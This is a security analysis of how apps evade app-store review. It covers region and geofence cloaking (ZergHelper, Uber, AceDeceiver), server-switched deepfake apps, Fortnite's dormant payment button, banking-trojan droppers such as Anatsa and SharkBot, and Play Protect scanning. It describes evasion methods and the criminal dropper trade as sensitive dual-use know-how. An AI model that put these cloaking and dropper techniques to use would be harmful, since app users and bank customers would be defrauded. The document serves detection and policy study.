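In October 2015, Apple approved an app called Happy Daily English, which was an app for studying English outside China but opened a store for pirated iPhone apps in China. *Pirated iOS App Store's Client Successfully Evaded Apple iOS Code Review*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes it as a complex and fully working store. The company named the app ZergHelper.

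ZergHelper was in the App Store for 112 days, from October 30 to February 19, according to SecurityWeek. Researcher Claud Xiao, quoted in *How ZergHelper Evaded App Review* (Tsai, 2016), writes that nobody seems to have noticed the hidden store until a user discussed it on a Chinese developer forum. Xiao's team alerted Apple that day, and Apple removed the app a few hours later. Complaints are an unreliable way to detect this kind of app, because the people who saw the hidden store often wanted free apps.

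The researchers classed ZergHelper as risky software and found no malicious functions in it. But a store inside an approved app can offer programs that Apple has never examined. Trend Micro, another security company, described a similar case in 2017. In that case, a hidden store asked for the user's Apple ID and still offered a tool for removing the iPhone's restrictions after Apple had pulled it from the App Store.

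Reviewing an app again doesn't reveal behavior limited to certain regions if the reviewer is outside them each time. Palo Alto Networks also found three wallpaper apps, which it named AceDeceiver, that behaved differently by region. They passed Apple's review at least seven times between July 2015 and February 2016, three times as new apps and four times as updates.

Uber's ride-hailing app could recognize an iPhone even after the owner had erased it, which Apple's rules forbade. 9to5Mac quotes a 2017 New York Times report that Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, told engineers to draw a geofence, a virtual boundary on a map, around Apple's headquarters in Cupertino, California. Uber disguised the phone-identifying code only inside that boundary.

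This was a weak form of cloaking because anyone outside the boundary could find the code, as Apple engineers at other offices did, according to The Express Tribune. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, then told Kalanick to stop or lose Uber's place in the App Store, and Kalanick gave in. Lui (2017), in *Uber Denies Tracking Users Who Have Deleted the Ride-Hailing App*, reports that Uber said it was preventing fraud in places such as China, where drivers registered several accounts on stolen iPhones and accepted rides from them to earn bonuses. Preventing fraud is a believable reason for identifying phones, but it doesn't explain why Uber hid the practice from Apple.

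Gambling apps have also behaved differently by location. In 2021, the developer Kosta Eleftheriou found a children's game called Jungle Runner 2k21 that became an online casino when someone opened it through a Turkish internet connection. Developers may not have to write such a check themselves. iDrop News' *Apple Is Losing the Battle against Deepfake AI Image Apps* reports 9to5Mac's finding that some apps use a common code base to hide their real interface near Apple's offices. Once screeners find that code in one app, they can search all submissions for it, though a match should lead to a closer look rather than automatic rejection.

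### Fortnite's delayed payment button

In early August 2020, Epic Games submitted a new version of its game Fortnite to Apple. It contained an option to buy the game's currency directly from Epic, which Epic had not disclosed and which did not appear during review. On August 13, Epic turned the option on from its server, with a lower price than players paid through Apple's purchase system. Apple removed Fortnite the same day, and Epic sued.

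Epic, a well-known company with a verified identity, hid the button to challenge Apple's commission of up to 30%, not to scam users. Apple's review missed it, so a developer's good reputation is a poor reason to skip checking for dormant features. The button was easy to find afterwards because Epic announced it and any player could see it.

At a hearing that September, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told Epic's lawyers that the company had lied by omission. Her ruling a year later rejected most of Epic's claims that Apple was breaking competition law, though she ordered Apple to let developers point customers to other ways to pay. On the hidden button, she found that Epic had broken its developer agreement and that Apple had acted lawfully in ending it. Epic owed Apple 30% of the roughly $12.2 million that iPhone players had paid Epic directly from August to October 2020, or about $3.65 million,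 plus a share of later payments.

Most of that money came in after Apple had removed the game. Removal stops new downloads but doesn't change copies already on people's phones, so existing players could still use Epic's payment button. To protect existing users from a harmful feature, a store also needs a way to disable the installed app or warn the people who have it.

### Accounts and ads

Uber's app also behaved differently by account, although the known targets were city officials, not app reviewers. The New York Times reported in March 2017 that Uber used a program called Greyball to identify officials trying to catch illegal rides. One clue was a payment card from a police credit union. Uber then showed those users imaginary cars or none. The company defended the program as protection against abusive users, but soon banned its use against officials. An app could recognize an app store's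 testers the same way if they all paid with cards from one employer.

In the largest recent case, which version users saw depended on how they had reached the app. WIRED's November 2026 investigation of disguised apps for making sexual deepfakes (fake images and videos of real people) linked more than 400 apps and web domains. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the apps were traced to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company.

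Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the nonprofit AI Forensics, examined the code of the apps and their websites. In a WIRED passage that Tsai quotes, Bouchaud explains that each new download sent the server a unique identifier, the user's language and where the user had come from. The server replied with an instruction to show either the explicit version or the ordinary one. Bouchaud found no complete list of the criteria the server used, but arriving from certain ads on Meta's platforms seemed to be one.

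Bouchaud's report describes a hairstyle and clothing app from Google Play. 林 (2026), in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*, a Taiwanese news article, summarizes the test. Installed from the store's normal page, the app offered ordinary photo editing. Users who came through a Meta ad could get a different interface in a web view, with tools for making sexual images. The same article gives the counts:

| What was counted | Number |
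|---|---|
| App records that AI Forensics linked to the network | 444 |
| Of these, apps still on Google Play on September 11, 2026 | 27 |
| Of these, apps still in Apple's App Store on that date | 21 |
| Meta ads since January 2026 that matched the network's pattern | over 84,000 |
| Apps that Apple removed after WIRED sent it the web domains | 19 |
| Ad accounts and other items that Meta acted against | 11,600 |
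| Apps that Meta barred from advertising | 209 |

The 444 apps were not all in the stores at the same time, so the count doesn't measure how many apps reviewers missed at any one time. Google had removed most of the related apps before WIRED contacted it. The 19 apps that Apple removed are separate from the 19 fake advertising apps that Saleh found the same autumn.

Apple told WIRED that the apps had followed its rules during review and that the developers had later changed the web content the apps loaded. Bouchaud describes a choice made at each download. Both accounts can be true, but they differ on whether there was anything to find during review. No reviewer could have found the explicit pages if they did not exist yet. If they did, a reviewer might have reached them by sending the server the information that an ad would have sent. Testers can follow the ads themselves only after approval,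 because the ads lead to published apps.

Because the network needed customers, it had to advertise the feature that it hid from reviewers. A store that compared an app's ads with its description could have found the mismatch without examining any code. Reporters have been doing this for years. In an earlier case, 404 Media found apps advertised as able to make nude images of people without their consent, and Apple removed three of them only after 404 Media sent links to the apps and their ads. AppleInsider describes one such app that offered to put any face into a video from the user's "favorite website" and suggested a pornography site.

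### Finding screens that no tap opens

Static analysis can still help when the hidden interface is inside the submitted file. Yeonjoon Lee and colleagues tested this in *Understanding iOS-based Crowdturfing Through Hidden UI Analysis* (USENIX Security, 2019) by looking for apps that secretly recruited people for crowdturfing, which means paying a crowd to post fake reviews or push an app up the rankings.

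In an ordinary app, users can reach most screens by tapping through others. The hidden screens instead opened when a condition was met, such as a certain reply from a server, and had little to do with the rest of the app. The researchers' tool, Cruiser, mapped how each app's screens were connected, picked out the ones that opened on a condition, and checked their text for signs of crowdturfing. The team found such hidden screens in 93 of about 28,000 iPhone apps, or roughly one in 300.

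The true share of apps with hidden interfaces could be higher, since the study covered only one kind of abuse. Cruiser's method would also have trouble with the deepfake network, because those apps loaded their explicit interface as a web page and the submitted file might contain only an empty browser window and an address. The method is much better suited to finding a casino packed into the puzzle game than one loaded from a website.

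### Apple's October 2026 rule

On October 16, 2026, about two weeks before WIRED published, Apple moved its ban on hidden features from guideline 2.3.1 to the new guideline 2.5.19. Apple's *Strengthening App Review Guidelines against nonconsensual intimate imagery and bait-and-switch apps* (2026) presents the move as clarifying a longstanding ban on misrepresenting an app during review and then changing it.

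Apple had already set out both the ban and the threat of expulsion. Its April 2026 guidelines warned that developers who tried "to trick the review process" would lose their apps and be expelled. Rijo reads the update largely as a restatement in sharper language, and points out that Apple's summary is worded differently from the guidelines. The difference could matter to honest developers. The summary gives the example of adding features that were not in the submitted version, which, taken literally, would include some mini-programs and over-the-air updates that Apple permits elsewhere.

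Tsai objects that Apple admits the apps already broke its rules, yet responds by strengthening the rules. The documented cases mostly support his wider point that review can only police bait-and-switch afterwards, since people found the hidden versions of ZergHelper, Uber and the deepfake apps only after Apple had approved them. But these are also the cases most likely to become public, because when a reviewer catches a cloaked app before publication, it appears publicly at most in Apple's yearly total of rejections for hidden features.

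A clearer rule can still help once a store has evidence. Apple won its claim over Fortnite's payment button because Epic had broken a written agreement. But guideline 2.5.19 doesn't help a reviewer in California see what an app shows in Turkey, and it is unlikely to deter a network that at times published dozens of apps a week and presumably expected to lose many of them.

### Testing the way ordinary users arrive

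A store can make its testers harder to recognize by having them use ordinary home and mobile connections in several countries, sign up for their own accounts as well as using the demo account, and install the published app through its ads. One session from China would probably have exposed ZergHelper. Apple and Google know where an app's downloads come from, so they can start with the countries and ads that produce the most downloads.

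The store should repeat these tests after approval without telling the developer when. It could reasonably test a day, a week and a month later, and again whenever downloads jump or a new set of ads appears. In each session, the tester records the screens, the server's replies, the permissions the app requests and the payment methods it offers. If the same file gives two testers different results, something outside the file must be causing the difference, and the recorded replies often show what it is.

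Most differences will be innocent, such as a translated menu, a local price or new wording on a button, and flagging them all would overwhelm the reviewers. The comparison should therefore flag only changes in the app's purpose or in what it can take from the user. A person should immediately review a children's game that shows a form for depositing money, or a photo editor that opens an unlisted website for some visitors only.

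### How many sessions are enough

If an app shows its hidden version in a share *p* of sessions, chosen at random, the chance of catching it at least once in *n* sessions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, ten sessions have about a 10% chance of catching it, because the chance that all ten miss it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The other columns use the same formula with different values of *p*.

| Sessions | Hidden version in 1% of sessions | Testers use the right ad, which shows it half the time | Server recognizes every tester |
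|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 100 | 63% | almost 100% | 0% |
| 300 | 95% | almost 100% | 0% |

Ten sessions opened through the right ad are therefore more likely to expose the hidden behavior than 300 random ones. If the server recognizes the testers, *p* is zero for them, and they will see only harmless screens however many sessions they run. AceDeceiver's seven approvals are consistent with this.

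Real testers fall somewhere between the first and last columns. Suppose the server has a 50% chance of recognizing any one test setup, meaning a particular combination of phone, account and connection. A store that runs all 300 sessions from one setup has at most a 48% chance of catching the hidden version, because half the time the server recognizes the setup and conceals that version in every session. Dividing the same sessions among ten unrelated setups raises this to about 75%. Using 300 setups for one session each gives only 78%, so most of the benefit comes from the first few setups. These gains depend on the setups being unrelated, and ten phones on the same office network may count as one setup.

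Testing every app this way would be expensive but not unreasonable. Apple received 9.1 million submissions in 2025, so 300 sessions each would come to about 2.7 billion sessions. At one minute per session, that would keep roughly 5,200 phones running around the clock for a year, not counting the work of reviewing the results. A store would do better to give most apps a few sessions and save the large tests for apps that load their main screen from a server, give different testers different replies, or advertise something their store page leaves out.

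## Dropper apps that fetch banking trojans after installation

A dropper is an app whose real purpose is to install another app. It often works as advertised, then later fetches a malicious program, called the payload, from the developer's server. The store never receives the payload, so testers may find nothing harmful even when they connect from the right country and arrive through the right ad. Reviewers can only look for signs of what the dropper will do.

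In the best-documented cases, the payload is a banking trojan, a program that steals bank logins or uses the victim's phone to move money. Researchers have followed an Android trojan called Anatsa, or TeaBot, since 2020. Most public information about it comes from companies that sell protection against such programs and benefit if the threat looks large. But they usually publish the names and digital fingerprints of the apps they find, so Google and rival companies can check their work.

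### How a document reader delivered Anatsa in 2025

*Anatsa Targets North America; Uses Proven Mobile Campaign Process* (2025), by ThreatFabric, a Dutch company that sells fraud detection to banks, describes a campaign against bank customers in the United States and Canada. The dropper was called Document Viewer - File Reader. The Hacker News, citing the research firm Sensor Tower, reports that the app appeared on Google Play on May 7, 2025. Its developer account was named "Hybrid Cars Simulator, Drift & Racing".

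For about six weeks the app was a genuine document reader, and it became one of the three most popular free tools in the US store. Then an update added code that downloaded Anatsa and installed it as a separate app, disguised as a "PDF Update". ThreatFabric dates this phase to June 24–30. People who had already installed the clean version could also receive the update, which put them at risk along with that week's new users.

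Anatsa's droppers attack only certain phones. *Android Document Readers and Deception*, published by the cloud security company Zscaler in August 2025, found that the dropper checks the phone's model and looks for signs of an emulator. If the phone doesn't qualify or the server is off, the user sees an ordinary file manager. A dropper described in ThreatFabric's *Anatsa Trojan Returns* (2024) attacked only Samsung phones running one version of Android in seven countries and territories.

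On a phone that qualifies, the Anatsa trojan arrives disguised as an update and requests access to Android's accessibility services. These let an app read the screen and press buttons for people who have difficulty doing so. If the user agrees, Anatsa grants itself further permissions, including access to text messages. It can then record passwords, cover a banking app with a fake login page and make payments.

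Some victims who opened their banking app saw a notice about scheduled maintenance instead. ThreatFabric believes the notice was meant to keep them from calling the bank. Zscaler found almost the same text in place of a fake login page for the trading app Robinhood, and considers it one of many unfinished pages. The notice may have started as a placeholder, though it would delay a call to the bank either way.

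| Stage | Who could see it | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Google approves a working utility | Reviewer, store | The developer account's history and the permissions the app requests |
| The app gathers users | Store | Download growth, ads and reviews |
| An update adds the dropper code | Store | The difference between the two versions |
| The server chooses devices | Phone, or a tester whose phone qualifies | A message describing the phone, and replies that differ between phones |
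| The false update arrives | Phone, user | A new app that did not come from Google Play |
| The new app asks for accessibility access | Phone, user | The request and the user's answer |
| Money leaves the account | Bank | An unusual payment, and perhaps a complaint about "maintenance" |

The store has its best chance to catch the dropper at the third stage, because it has both versions of the app and can ask why a document reader now installs other apps. It never sees the request for accessibility access, which comes from the payload. The bank sees the fraud late and has little evidence of it. Fraud systems have trouble detecting the payment because it comes from the customer's usual phone, according to ThreatFabric's *Anatsa banking Trojan hits UK, US and DACH with new campaign* (2023).

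In its 2024 report, ThreatFabric advises banks to ask customers who report strange payments whether they have newly installed apps and whether any app has accessibility access. Passing the answers on to Google could help it find a dropper while the app is still gaining users.

### Installs, time in the store and targets

The early campaigns had the most installs. ITPro's *Over 300,000 Android users downloaded banking trojan malware*, which covers ThreatFabric's 2021 research, attributes over 200,000 dropper installs to Anatsa. The criminals manually turned on delivery of the trojan when they wanted more victims in a particular region, so an automated test at any other time would have found nothing.

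By 2023 the people publishing these droppers had prepared for removals by keeping a clean backup app under a second developer account. They published a new dropper within days or weeks of losing the last one. ThreatFabric reported over 30,000 installs from that campaign in June, but later put the total for the first half of the year at over 130,000.

Zscaler's *Technical Analysis of Anatsa Campaigns* described two more apps in May 2024. The most recent case with public findings from Zscaler is a file reader it reported on April 27, 2026. Cyber Security News' *Fake Document Reader On Google Play With 10K Downloads Installing Anatsa Malware* (2026) describes it.

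| Campaign | Droppers | Installs | What is known of the timing | Targets | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 6 | Over 130,000 | New droppers followed removals within days or weeks | Almost 600 financial apps | ThreatFabric, ThreatFabric |
| November 2023 to February 2024 | 5 | Over 100,000 | One turned malicious a week after release | Slovakia, Slovenia and Czechia added | ThreatFabric |
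| Reported May 2024 | 2 | Over 70,000 | Not given | Over 650 financial institutions | Zscaler |
| May to June 2025 | 1 | Over 50,000, or about 90,000 | Released May 7, malicious June 24–30 | More US banking apps added | ThreatFabric, The Hacker News |
| Reported August 2025 | Several | Over 50,000 for many of the apps | Not given | Over 831 financial institutions | Zscaler |
| Reported April 2026 | 1 | Over 10,000 | Not given | Over 831 financial institutions | Cyber Security News |

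The two install figures for 2025 can both be right because Google Play shows installs in bands, so an app with 90,000 installs appears as "50,000+". That app is the only one in the table with dates for most of its history. It spent at least 54 days in the store but delivered the trojan for only about seven of them, so total time in the store can greatly overstate how long a dropper was dangerous.

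Install counts also overstate the number of victims. To become a victim, a user needed a qualifying phone and normally had to accept the fake update and grant accessibility access. Cyber Security News describes the 2026 installation as silent, but Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Mobile statistics* (2026) describes an Anatsa PDF reader from the same quarter, possibly the same app, that asked users to install an update. None of these reports gives the number of infected phones or the amount stolen, although in 2023 ThreatFabric knew of several confirmed cases of fraud that led to losses.

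The companies' largest totals for malicious apps include much more than banking trojans. In 2025 Zscaler reported 77 malicious apps from many malware families, with over 19 million installs. In 2024 it had counted more than 90 apps with 5.5 million installs and put Anatsa's share of the malware at 2%. That is about two apps, which matches the two Anatsa apps it described.

In response to the 2025 report, Google told The Hacker News that it had removed all the identified apps and that Play Protect, its scanner on users' phones, can warn about or block apps known to behave maliciously. In that statement, Google did not confirm or dispute the install counts, or say whether it had found the app before ThreatFabric did.

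### Why Anatsa's dropper stopped loading remote code

Older droppers worked in more steps. The 2024 reports by ThreatFabric and Zscaler describe a dropper that downloaded settings, then downloaded code that it ran inside itself to fetch the trojan. By August 2025, Zscaler found that the dropper no longer loaded remote code and installed the trojan directly.

The criminals probably stopped loading code in the dropper because Google had become good at catching apps that do this. They still used the technique in the trojan itself, which hid program code and loaded it while running but did not have to pass through Google Play.

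An advertisement in Kaspersky's *Overview of Google Play threats sold on the dark web* supports this reading. The seller warned that one version of a tool was unsuitable for Google Play because the store blocked 80% of apps with that kind of code loader. The 80% figure is a criminal's estimate from 2023 or earlier, so it is weak evidence of the exact rate.

The developers may also have wanted a more reliable dropper. Zscaler calls the new method streamlined, and a dropper that makes fewer downloads has fewer that can fail.

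The new dropper also kept its text encrypted until the text was needed, which hinders static analysis, and looked for emulators, which hinders dynamic analysis. These changes suggest that the criminals took both kinds of check seriously. Google's weakness seems to have been in judging what an app's code was for. Without remote code, the dropper's own file has to contain the instructions for installing the trojan, so a screener can find them. But those instructions alone don't show that an app is malicious, because a file manager may have a good reason to install apps.

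### SharkBot and Joker

SharkBot is another banking trojan, and its droppers posed as antivirus and cleaning apps. In *SharkBot*, a report for the security company NCC Group, Segura and Govers describe a dropper that used accessibility services to press the installation buttons itself. It had over 1,000 downloads and had been on Google Play for at least 18 days when they detected it in February 2022. Some users had already complained in reviews that it did strange things.

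Shamshur and Ladutska (2022), in *Google is on guard*, found six SharkBot droppers from three developer accounts, with about 15,000 installs in total. Their employer, Check Point, sells phone security software. They found four of the apps on February 25 and reported them on March 3, and Google had removed them by March 9, so half of the time from discovery to removal passed before Google received the report. They found the other two in March, when the apps had almost no installs, but Google took up to 12 days to remove them.

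A later version of the SharkBot dropper stopped using accessibility access and instead asked users to install a fake antivirus update. Segura and Stokkel (2022), in *Sharkbot is back in Google Play*, found two such droppers with 10,000 and 50,000 installs. The droppers ran their harmful code only on phones with a British or Italian SIM card and at least one targeted banking app. A reviewer's test phone would seldom meet both conditions.

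Joker, which Google calls Bread, makes money without a separate trojan by secretly signing users up for paid services that appear on their phone bills. Each victim probably loses much less than a bank account holds, so the criminals need many victims. Google's *PHA Family Highlights Bread and Friends* (2020) reports up to 23 submissions in one day, and about 1,700 Joker apps that Google removed before anyone downloaded them. The post doesn't include the number of Joker apps that people did download.

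Joker also used clean first versions to gather users and build the reputation of developer accounts. According to Google, some contained all the fraud code except the line that starts it, while others requested the permissions but had no fraud code. An unused permission is therefore worth recording, even if the app is harmless so far. Joker was still common in 2025, when it made up the largest group among Zscaler's 77 apps, according to Malwarebytes' *77 malicious apps removed from Google Play Store*.

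### The trade in droppers

Criminals can buy a dropper instead of writing one. Kaspersky, which also sells security products, collected advertisements from nine underground forums between 2019 and 2023. In this trade, a loader is a tool that adds malicious code to an app on Google Play.

| Item for sale | Asking price |
|---|---|
| Loader for Google Play | $2,000–20,000, on average $6,975 |
| Google Play developer account | $60–200 |
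| One install, bought through ads | $0.10–1, on average $0.50 |
| Adding malware to an app meant for distribution outside Google Play | $50–100 per file |

These are asking prices, and many deals happen in private messages, so the real prices may differ. The gap between the first and last rows still suggests that Google's checks make malware more expensive to distribute. The gap is only a rough measure, because a buyer can reuse a loader but pays for the cheaper service per file. Kaspersky's *Cybercriminals use darknet to sell malicious Google Play apps* (2023) also mentions criminals who complain that official stores have become much harder to get into.

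At these prices, a store can hurt this business most by learning to recognize the loaders. Suppose a criminal buys an average loader for $6,975, an account for $200 and 10,000 installs at $0.50 each. The total is $12,175, and the account is less than 2% of it. If Google removes the app and bans the account, the criminal can start again with the same loader for $5,200, but starting again costs the full $12,175 if Google has also learned to recognize the loader.

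Identifying a dropper can also expose other criminals who use it. Trend Micro's *Examining New DawDropper Banking Dropper and DaaS on the Dark Web* describes a dropper that delivered four different banking trojans, including Anatsa. It also describes a dropper called Gymdrop, which was for rent on a forum and came with a control panel for managing the dropper and its payload. In some of the auctions that Kaspersky saw, sellers limited the number of copies, which makes discovery less likely and can raise the price.

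### Permission limits and their cost to honest developers

In 2022 Google tried to hinder droppers by allowing only certain categories of app, including file managers, to request permission to install other apps. The Hacker News' *These Dropper Apps on Play Store* (2022) describes two SharkBot droppers that got around the restriction. One opened a fake Google Play page in the phone's browser, which could still install apps, and the other posed as a file manager. In 2023 ThreatFabric reported that Anatsa's droppers imitated file tools for the same reason.

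The limit still helps screeners, because an installation request from a flashlight app now stands out and they can concentrate on the categories still allowed the permission. Honest developers outside those categories lose a convenience. A game, for instance, has to send players to the store for a companion app instead of installing it directly. Honest makers of file managers keep the permission but can expect closer inspection, because droppers use the same category.

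Accessibility services are a harder case because some people can't use a phone without them. Since 2017, Google has required developers to explain why an app needs this access, and ThreatFabric says the rule noticeably reduced abuse by droppers. Google later added a separate approval. Makers of screen readers and similar aids therefore do extra paperwork and may wait longer to publish, even though accessibility services exist for the people who use these aids. None of the security companies' reports measures these delays or counts wrongful refusals.

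Approving one version of an app also gives little assurance about the next. In November 2023, a cleaning app that delivered Anatsa requested accessibility access, supposedly to put power-hungry apps to sleep. Its first version did nothing harmful with the access, but an update a week later used the access to press buttons for the criminals. Google could require a new approval whenever the code that uses accessibility access changes. Honest developers would then have to wait again after changing that code, but not after unrelated changes such as spelling corrections.

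Criminals also respond to permission limits by making droppers that request fewer permissions. ITPro quotes researchers who called the droppers' small footprint a direct consequence of Google's restrictions. When SharkBot's dropper stopped using accessibility access, Segura and Stokkel judged that the dropper had become harder to detect before publication, but that the malware had also become harder to install because the user now had to agree. The change is probably better for users overall, but the reviewer has less to find, and the last decision is left to a user who believes they are updating an antivirus app.

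The limit on sending text messages had a similar effect on Joker. Google reports that Joker's makers largely switched to services that bill through a web page, partly because of this policy. The fraud continued, while developers of legitimate apps that sent texts for their users had to justify the permission to do so or give it up.

Rechecking updates doesn't take any function away from honest developers, but published accounts disagree about how thoroughly Google does it. Cyber Security News writes that Google's scans focus on an app's first version. Google, which is better placed to know, said in 2020 that it analyzes updates exactly the same way as new apps. If it still did so in June 2025, the update that delivered Anatsa passed a full analysis, and more analysis of the same kind would probably not have stopped it.

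Comparing each update with the previous version might have caught these droppers. If an update adds code for installing other apps, Google could have a person examine it, then release it to a few users first. This would not delay most honest developers, because few updates add such code. The maker of a legitimate file manager might wait several days to release a new feature, which would also delay any urgent security fix in the same update.

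## Scanning apps on the user's device after installation

A dropper's payload never passes through the store, but it has to run on the victim's phone, where a scanner can examine it. On Android phones with Google's services, that scanner is Play Protect. eWeek's *Google Play Protect Bolsters Android Mobile App Security* (2017) reported its launch and described it as basically an always-on antivirus tool. Play Protect checks every app on the phone, including those from Google Play, so it can catch an approved app that later turns harmful.

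### What Play Protect checks and when

Most of the checks compare apps with malware Google already knows about. The table draws on Google's *On-device protections*, its help page, and press accounts of the newest check.

| When | What Play Protect examines | What goes to Google |
|---|---|---|
| Before a download from Google Play | The app the user has chosen | Nothing new, since Google already has the app |
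| When the user installs an app from elsewhere | Similarity to known malware and other suspicious features | Data from an unfamiliar app, if the user agrees |
| Once a day | All installed apps | A request for verification, but only about suspicious apps |
| When the user starts a scan | All installed apps | A request for the latest information |
| When the phone is offline | Well-known harmful apps | Nothing until the phone reconnects, which starts a full scan |
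| While an app runs, on newer phones | How the app uses sensitive permissions and other apps | The app itself, if it behaves suspiciously |

In October 2023, Google introduced a code-level scan for unfamiliar apps, starting in India, because criminals had begun to alter each copy of a malicious app so that it no longer matched known samples (Google, 2023). When someone installs an app that Google has never scanned, Play Protect recommends a scan and sends data extracted from the app to Google, which soon replies whether the app looks safe. Users can also choose a setting that sends unknown apps to Google automatically.

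The code-level scan runs before the app has done anything on the phone, so it can miss a dormant trigger for the same reasons that store review does. Google later added live threat detection, which uses an AI model on the phone to monitor running apps for suspicious use of permissions and of other apps. According to Android Authority, some apps had behaved differently on people's phones than in Google's cloud tests. The publication quotes Google as saying that the feature can catch apps that "lie dormant for a time before engaging in suspicious activity". Wang and colleagues had already recommended monitoring apps on users' phones in 2013, after their Jekyll experiment.

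Live detection began on Google's Pixel phones, where it first covered apps that collect personal data without consent. Google (2025) extended it to apps that hide or change their icon, which makes them harder to find and remove. Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) announces further warnings about apps that forward text messages to another number and apps that use accessibility access to cover the screen with something the user can barely see. Google also scheduled a feature for the second half of 2026 that lets it send new detection rules to Android 17 phones as threats appear.

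All these warnings concern what an app does to the phone or to other apps, so they are well suited to catching banking trojans. Live detection would probably miss a puzzle game that opens a casino in a web view, because the game needs no sensitive permission and doesn't interfere with other apps.

### From warning to removal

Google's response depends on how dangerous it considers the app. Play Protect may only warn the user, or it may disable the app, which then stays on the phone with its data but can't run unless the user turns it back on. Google removes the most harmful apps automatically and can block users from reinstalling them. It can also reset an app's permissions on some versions of Android.

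Disabling an app also stops the copies that removal from the store leaves running, as it did with Fortnite in 2020.

### Apple's protections on the iPhone and the Mac

Apple mainly limits what any iPhone app can do, and doesn't run a comparable malware scanner on the phone. Each app runs in a sandbox, which lets it reach other apps' data and the phone's functions only in ways Apple permits. The phone also checks code signatures to block altered code.

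Apple's third tool is revocation, which means withdrawing the certificate behind a developer's signature so that apps signed with it stop opening. In January 2019 Apple revoked a certificate that Facebook was supposed to use only for employee apps, because Facebook had used it to give the public an app that collected their data. Facebook's internal apps stopped working too. When Apple finds a bad app in the App Store, it usually only removes the app from the store.

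Apple scans Macs for malware because people can install Mac software from anywhere. A built-in tool called XProtect checks an app against a list of known malware when the user first opens the app, when the app changes and when Apple updates the list. Apple also scans most software from outside the Mac App Store before developers distribute it, and can revoke approval later.

A sandbox works even against malware that nobody has identified yet. Anatsa reads the screens of banking apps on Android, but an iPhone app can't do this, whether or not Apple knows the app is malicious. A fake login page still works inside a sandbox, because the victim types the password into the malicious app itself. The sandbox also prevents third-party security apps from examining other apps, so iPhone owners depend on Apple to find such fakes.

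### Google's figures for 2025

Google reports that Play Protect scanned over 350 billion apps a day in 2025, counting repeated checks of the same apps. That is about 125 apps per device per day across the 2.8 billion devices that one of Google's newer protections covers, so the total mostly reflects how many apps people have installed. Google reported 125 billion scans a day in October 2023. The number of phones can't have nearly tripled since then, and Google doesn't explain the increase.

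The real-time scan also identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play. If Google counts every altered copy as a new app, these could be versions of far fewer programs.

A third figure, 266 million blocked installation attempts, comes from a protection against financial fraud. This protection blocks an app if the user got it from a source such as a web browser or messaging app and the app requests a permission that fraudsters often abuse. The attempts involved 872,000 different apps, an average of about 305 attempts per app. Google describes these apps only as high-risk, so some may have been harmless.

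Google doesn't report how many malicious apps Play Protect missed, how many legitimate ones it blocked, or how many apps from Google's own store it later disabled on people's phones. The last number, like Apple's count of bait-and-switch removals, would give a minimum for how many malicious apps review had approved.

### How unwanted apps reach phones

Google's two detection figures cover apps from outside its store, but the best independent study found that most unwanted apps came from the store. That study, *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020), used a security company's records from 12 million Android devices between June and September 2019. Google Play accounted for 87% of all installations and 67% of unwanted ones. "Unwanted" includes apps with abusive advertising as well as malware.

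Google Play was still the safest large source. About 0.6% of its installations were unwanted, compared with 3.2% for other app stores and 3.8% for web downloads. It delivered most of the unwanted apps because people used it much more than the other sources. Web downloads made up less than 0.1% of installations, so even a perfect block on them would have prevented few unwanted installations in 2019. Such a block may matter more for banking trojans, because one theft can cost a user far more than months of unwanted ads.

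Kotzias and colleagues also estimated that 10% to 24% of the devices encountered at least one unwanted app in those four months, depending on how many antivirus programs had to flag an app for it to count as unwanted. The devices belonged to the company's customers, mostly in North America, Europe, India and Japan, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

### How long malicious apps stay

*A Large-scale Temporal Measurement of Android Malicious Apps* (Shen, Vervier and Stringhini, 2022) tracked detections on 11.7 million devices with a Norton security app from January 2019 to February 2020. Android allowed Norton's app to warn people about a harmful app but not to delete it. After a warning, harmful apps stayed on the phone for an average of 24 days according to the paper's summary, or 20.2 according to its detailed results. The researchers counted only apps they had seen at least twice on the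 same device. This leaves out apps that people deleted right away, so the true average was probably shorter.

People reacted quickly when the harm was obvious. The 2021 version of *A Large-scale Temporal Measurement of Android Malicious Apps* reports that apps from the Koler family, which showed fake FBI warnings, stayed installed for half an hour on average, compared with almost nine days for a family of trojans called Ewind. Warnings are therefore least effective against the best-hidden apps, which is a good argument for letting a scanner disable an app without waiting for its owner to act.

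Harmful apps lasted an average of at least 77 days on Google Play and at least 34 days on other stores, based on the time between the first and last installations the team saw. Google removed an estimated 91% of the harmful files the team observed, but the team counted a file as removed once customers stopped installing it. Installations also stop when a developer replaces a file with a new version, so Google may have removed fewer.

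Removing an app from the store doesn't stop installed copies from being transferred to new phones. Samsung's transfer tool copied about 14,000 different harmful files to more than 35,000 new phones, where they stayed for an average of 93 days.

Play Protect presumably ran on most of these phones too, and either failed to detect the apps or didn't classify them as harmful enough to remove. The second explanation must be true of some of the apps. For example, Shen and colleagues counted apps containing the advertising component InMobi as harmful, although they describe InMobi as Google's preferred partner.

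### Current detection tests

Play Protect has improved a great deal since it began. AV-TEST, a German institute that rates security software, gave it zero out of six for protection in every listed test round from September 2017 to March 2019. AV-TEST's *The best antivirussoftware for Android* (2026) gave it 5.5 in September 2026.

| Test | Malicious apps | Play Protect's detection rate | False alarms |
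|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Comparatives, May 2026 | 3,156 | 98.9% | 8 on 500 clean apps |
| AV-TEST, six months to mid-2026 | Nearly 17,500 | 99.6% of brand-new malware, 99.8% of older malware | A series, on nearly 10,000 clean apps |

AV-Comparatives' *Mobile Security Review 2026* (2026) used real phones, and installed and opened every app the first scan had missed. Play Protect had the lowest detection rate of the nine products, though the highest was only 1.1 percentage points above it. In the AV-TEST results that Selinger (2026) reported, six of the 11 products caught everything, and Play Protect was the only one with repeated false alarms.

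If Play Protect's miss rate for new malicious apps had also been 1.1% in 2025, it would have missed about 300,000 of them in addition to the 27 million it caught.

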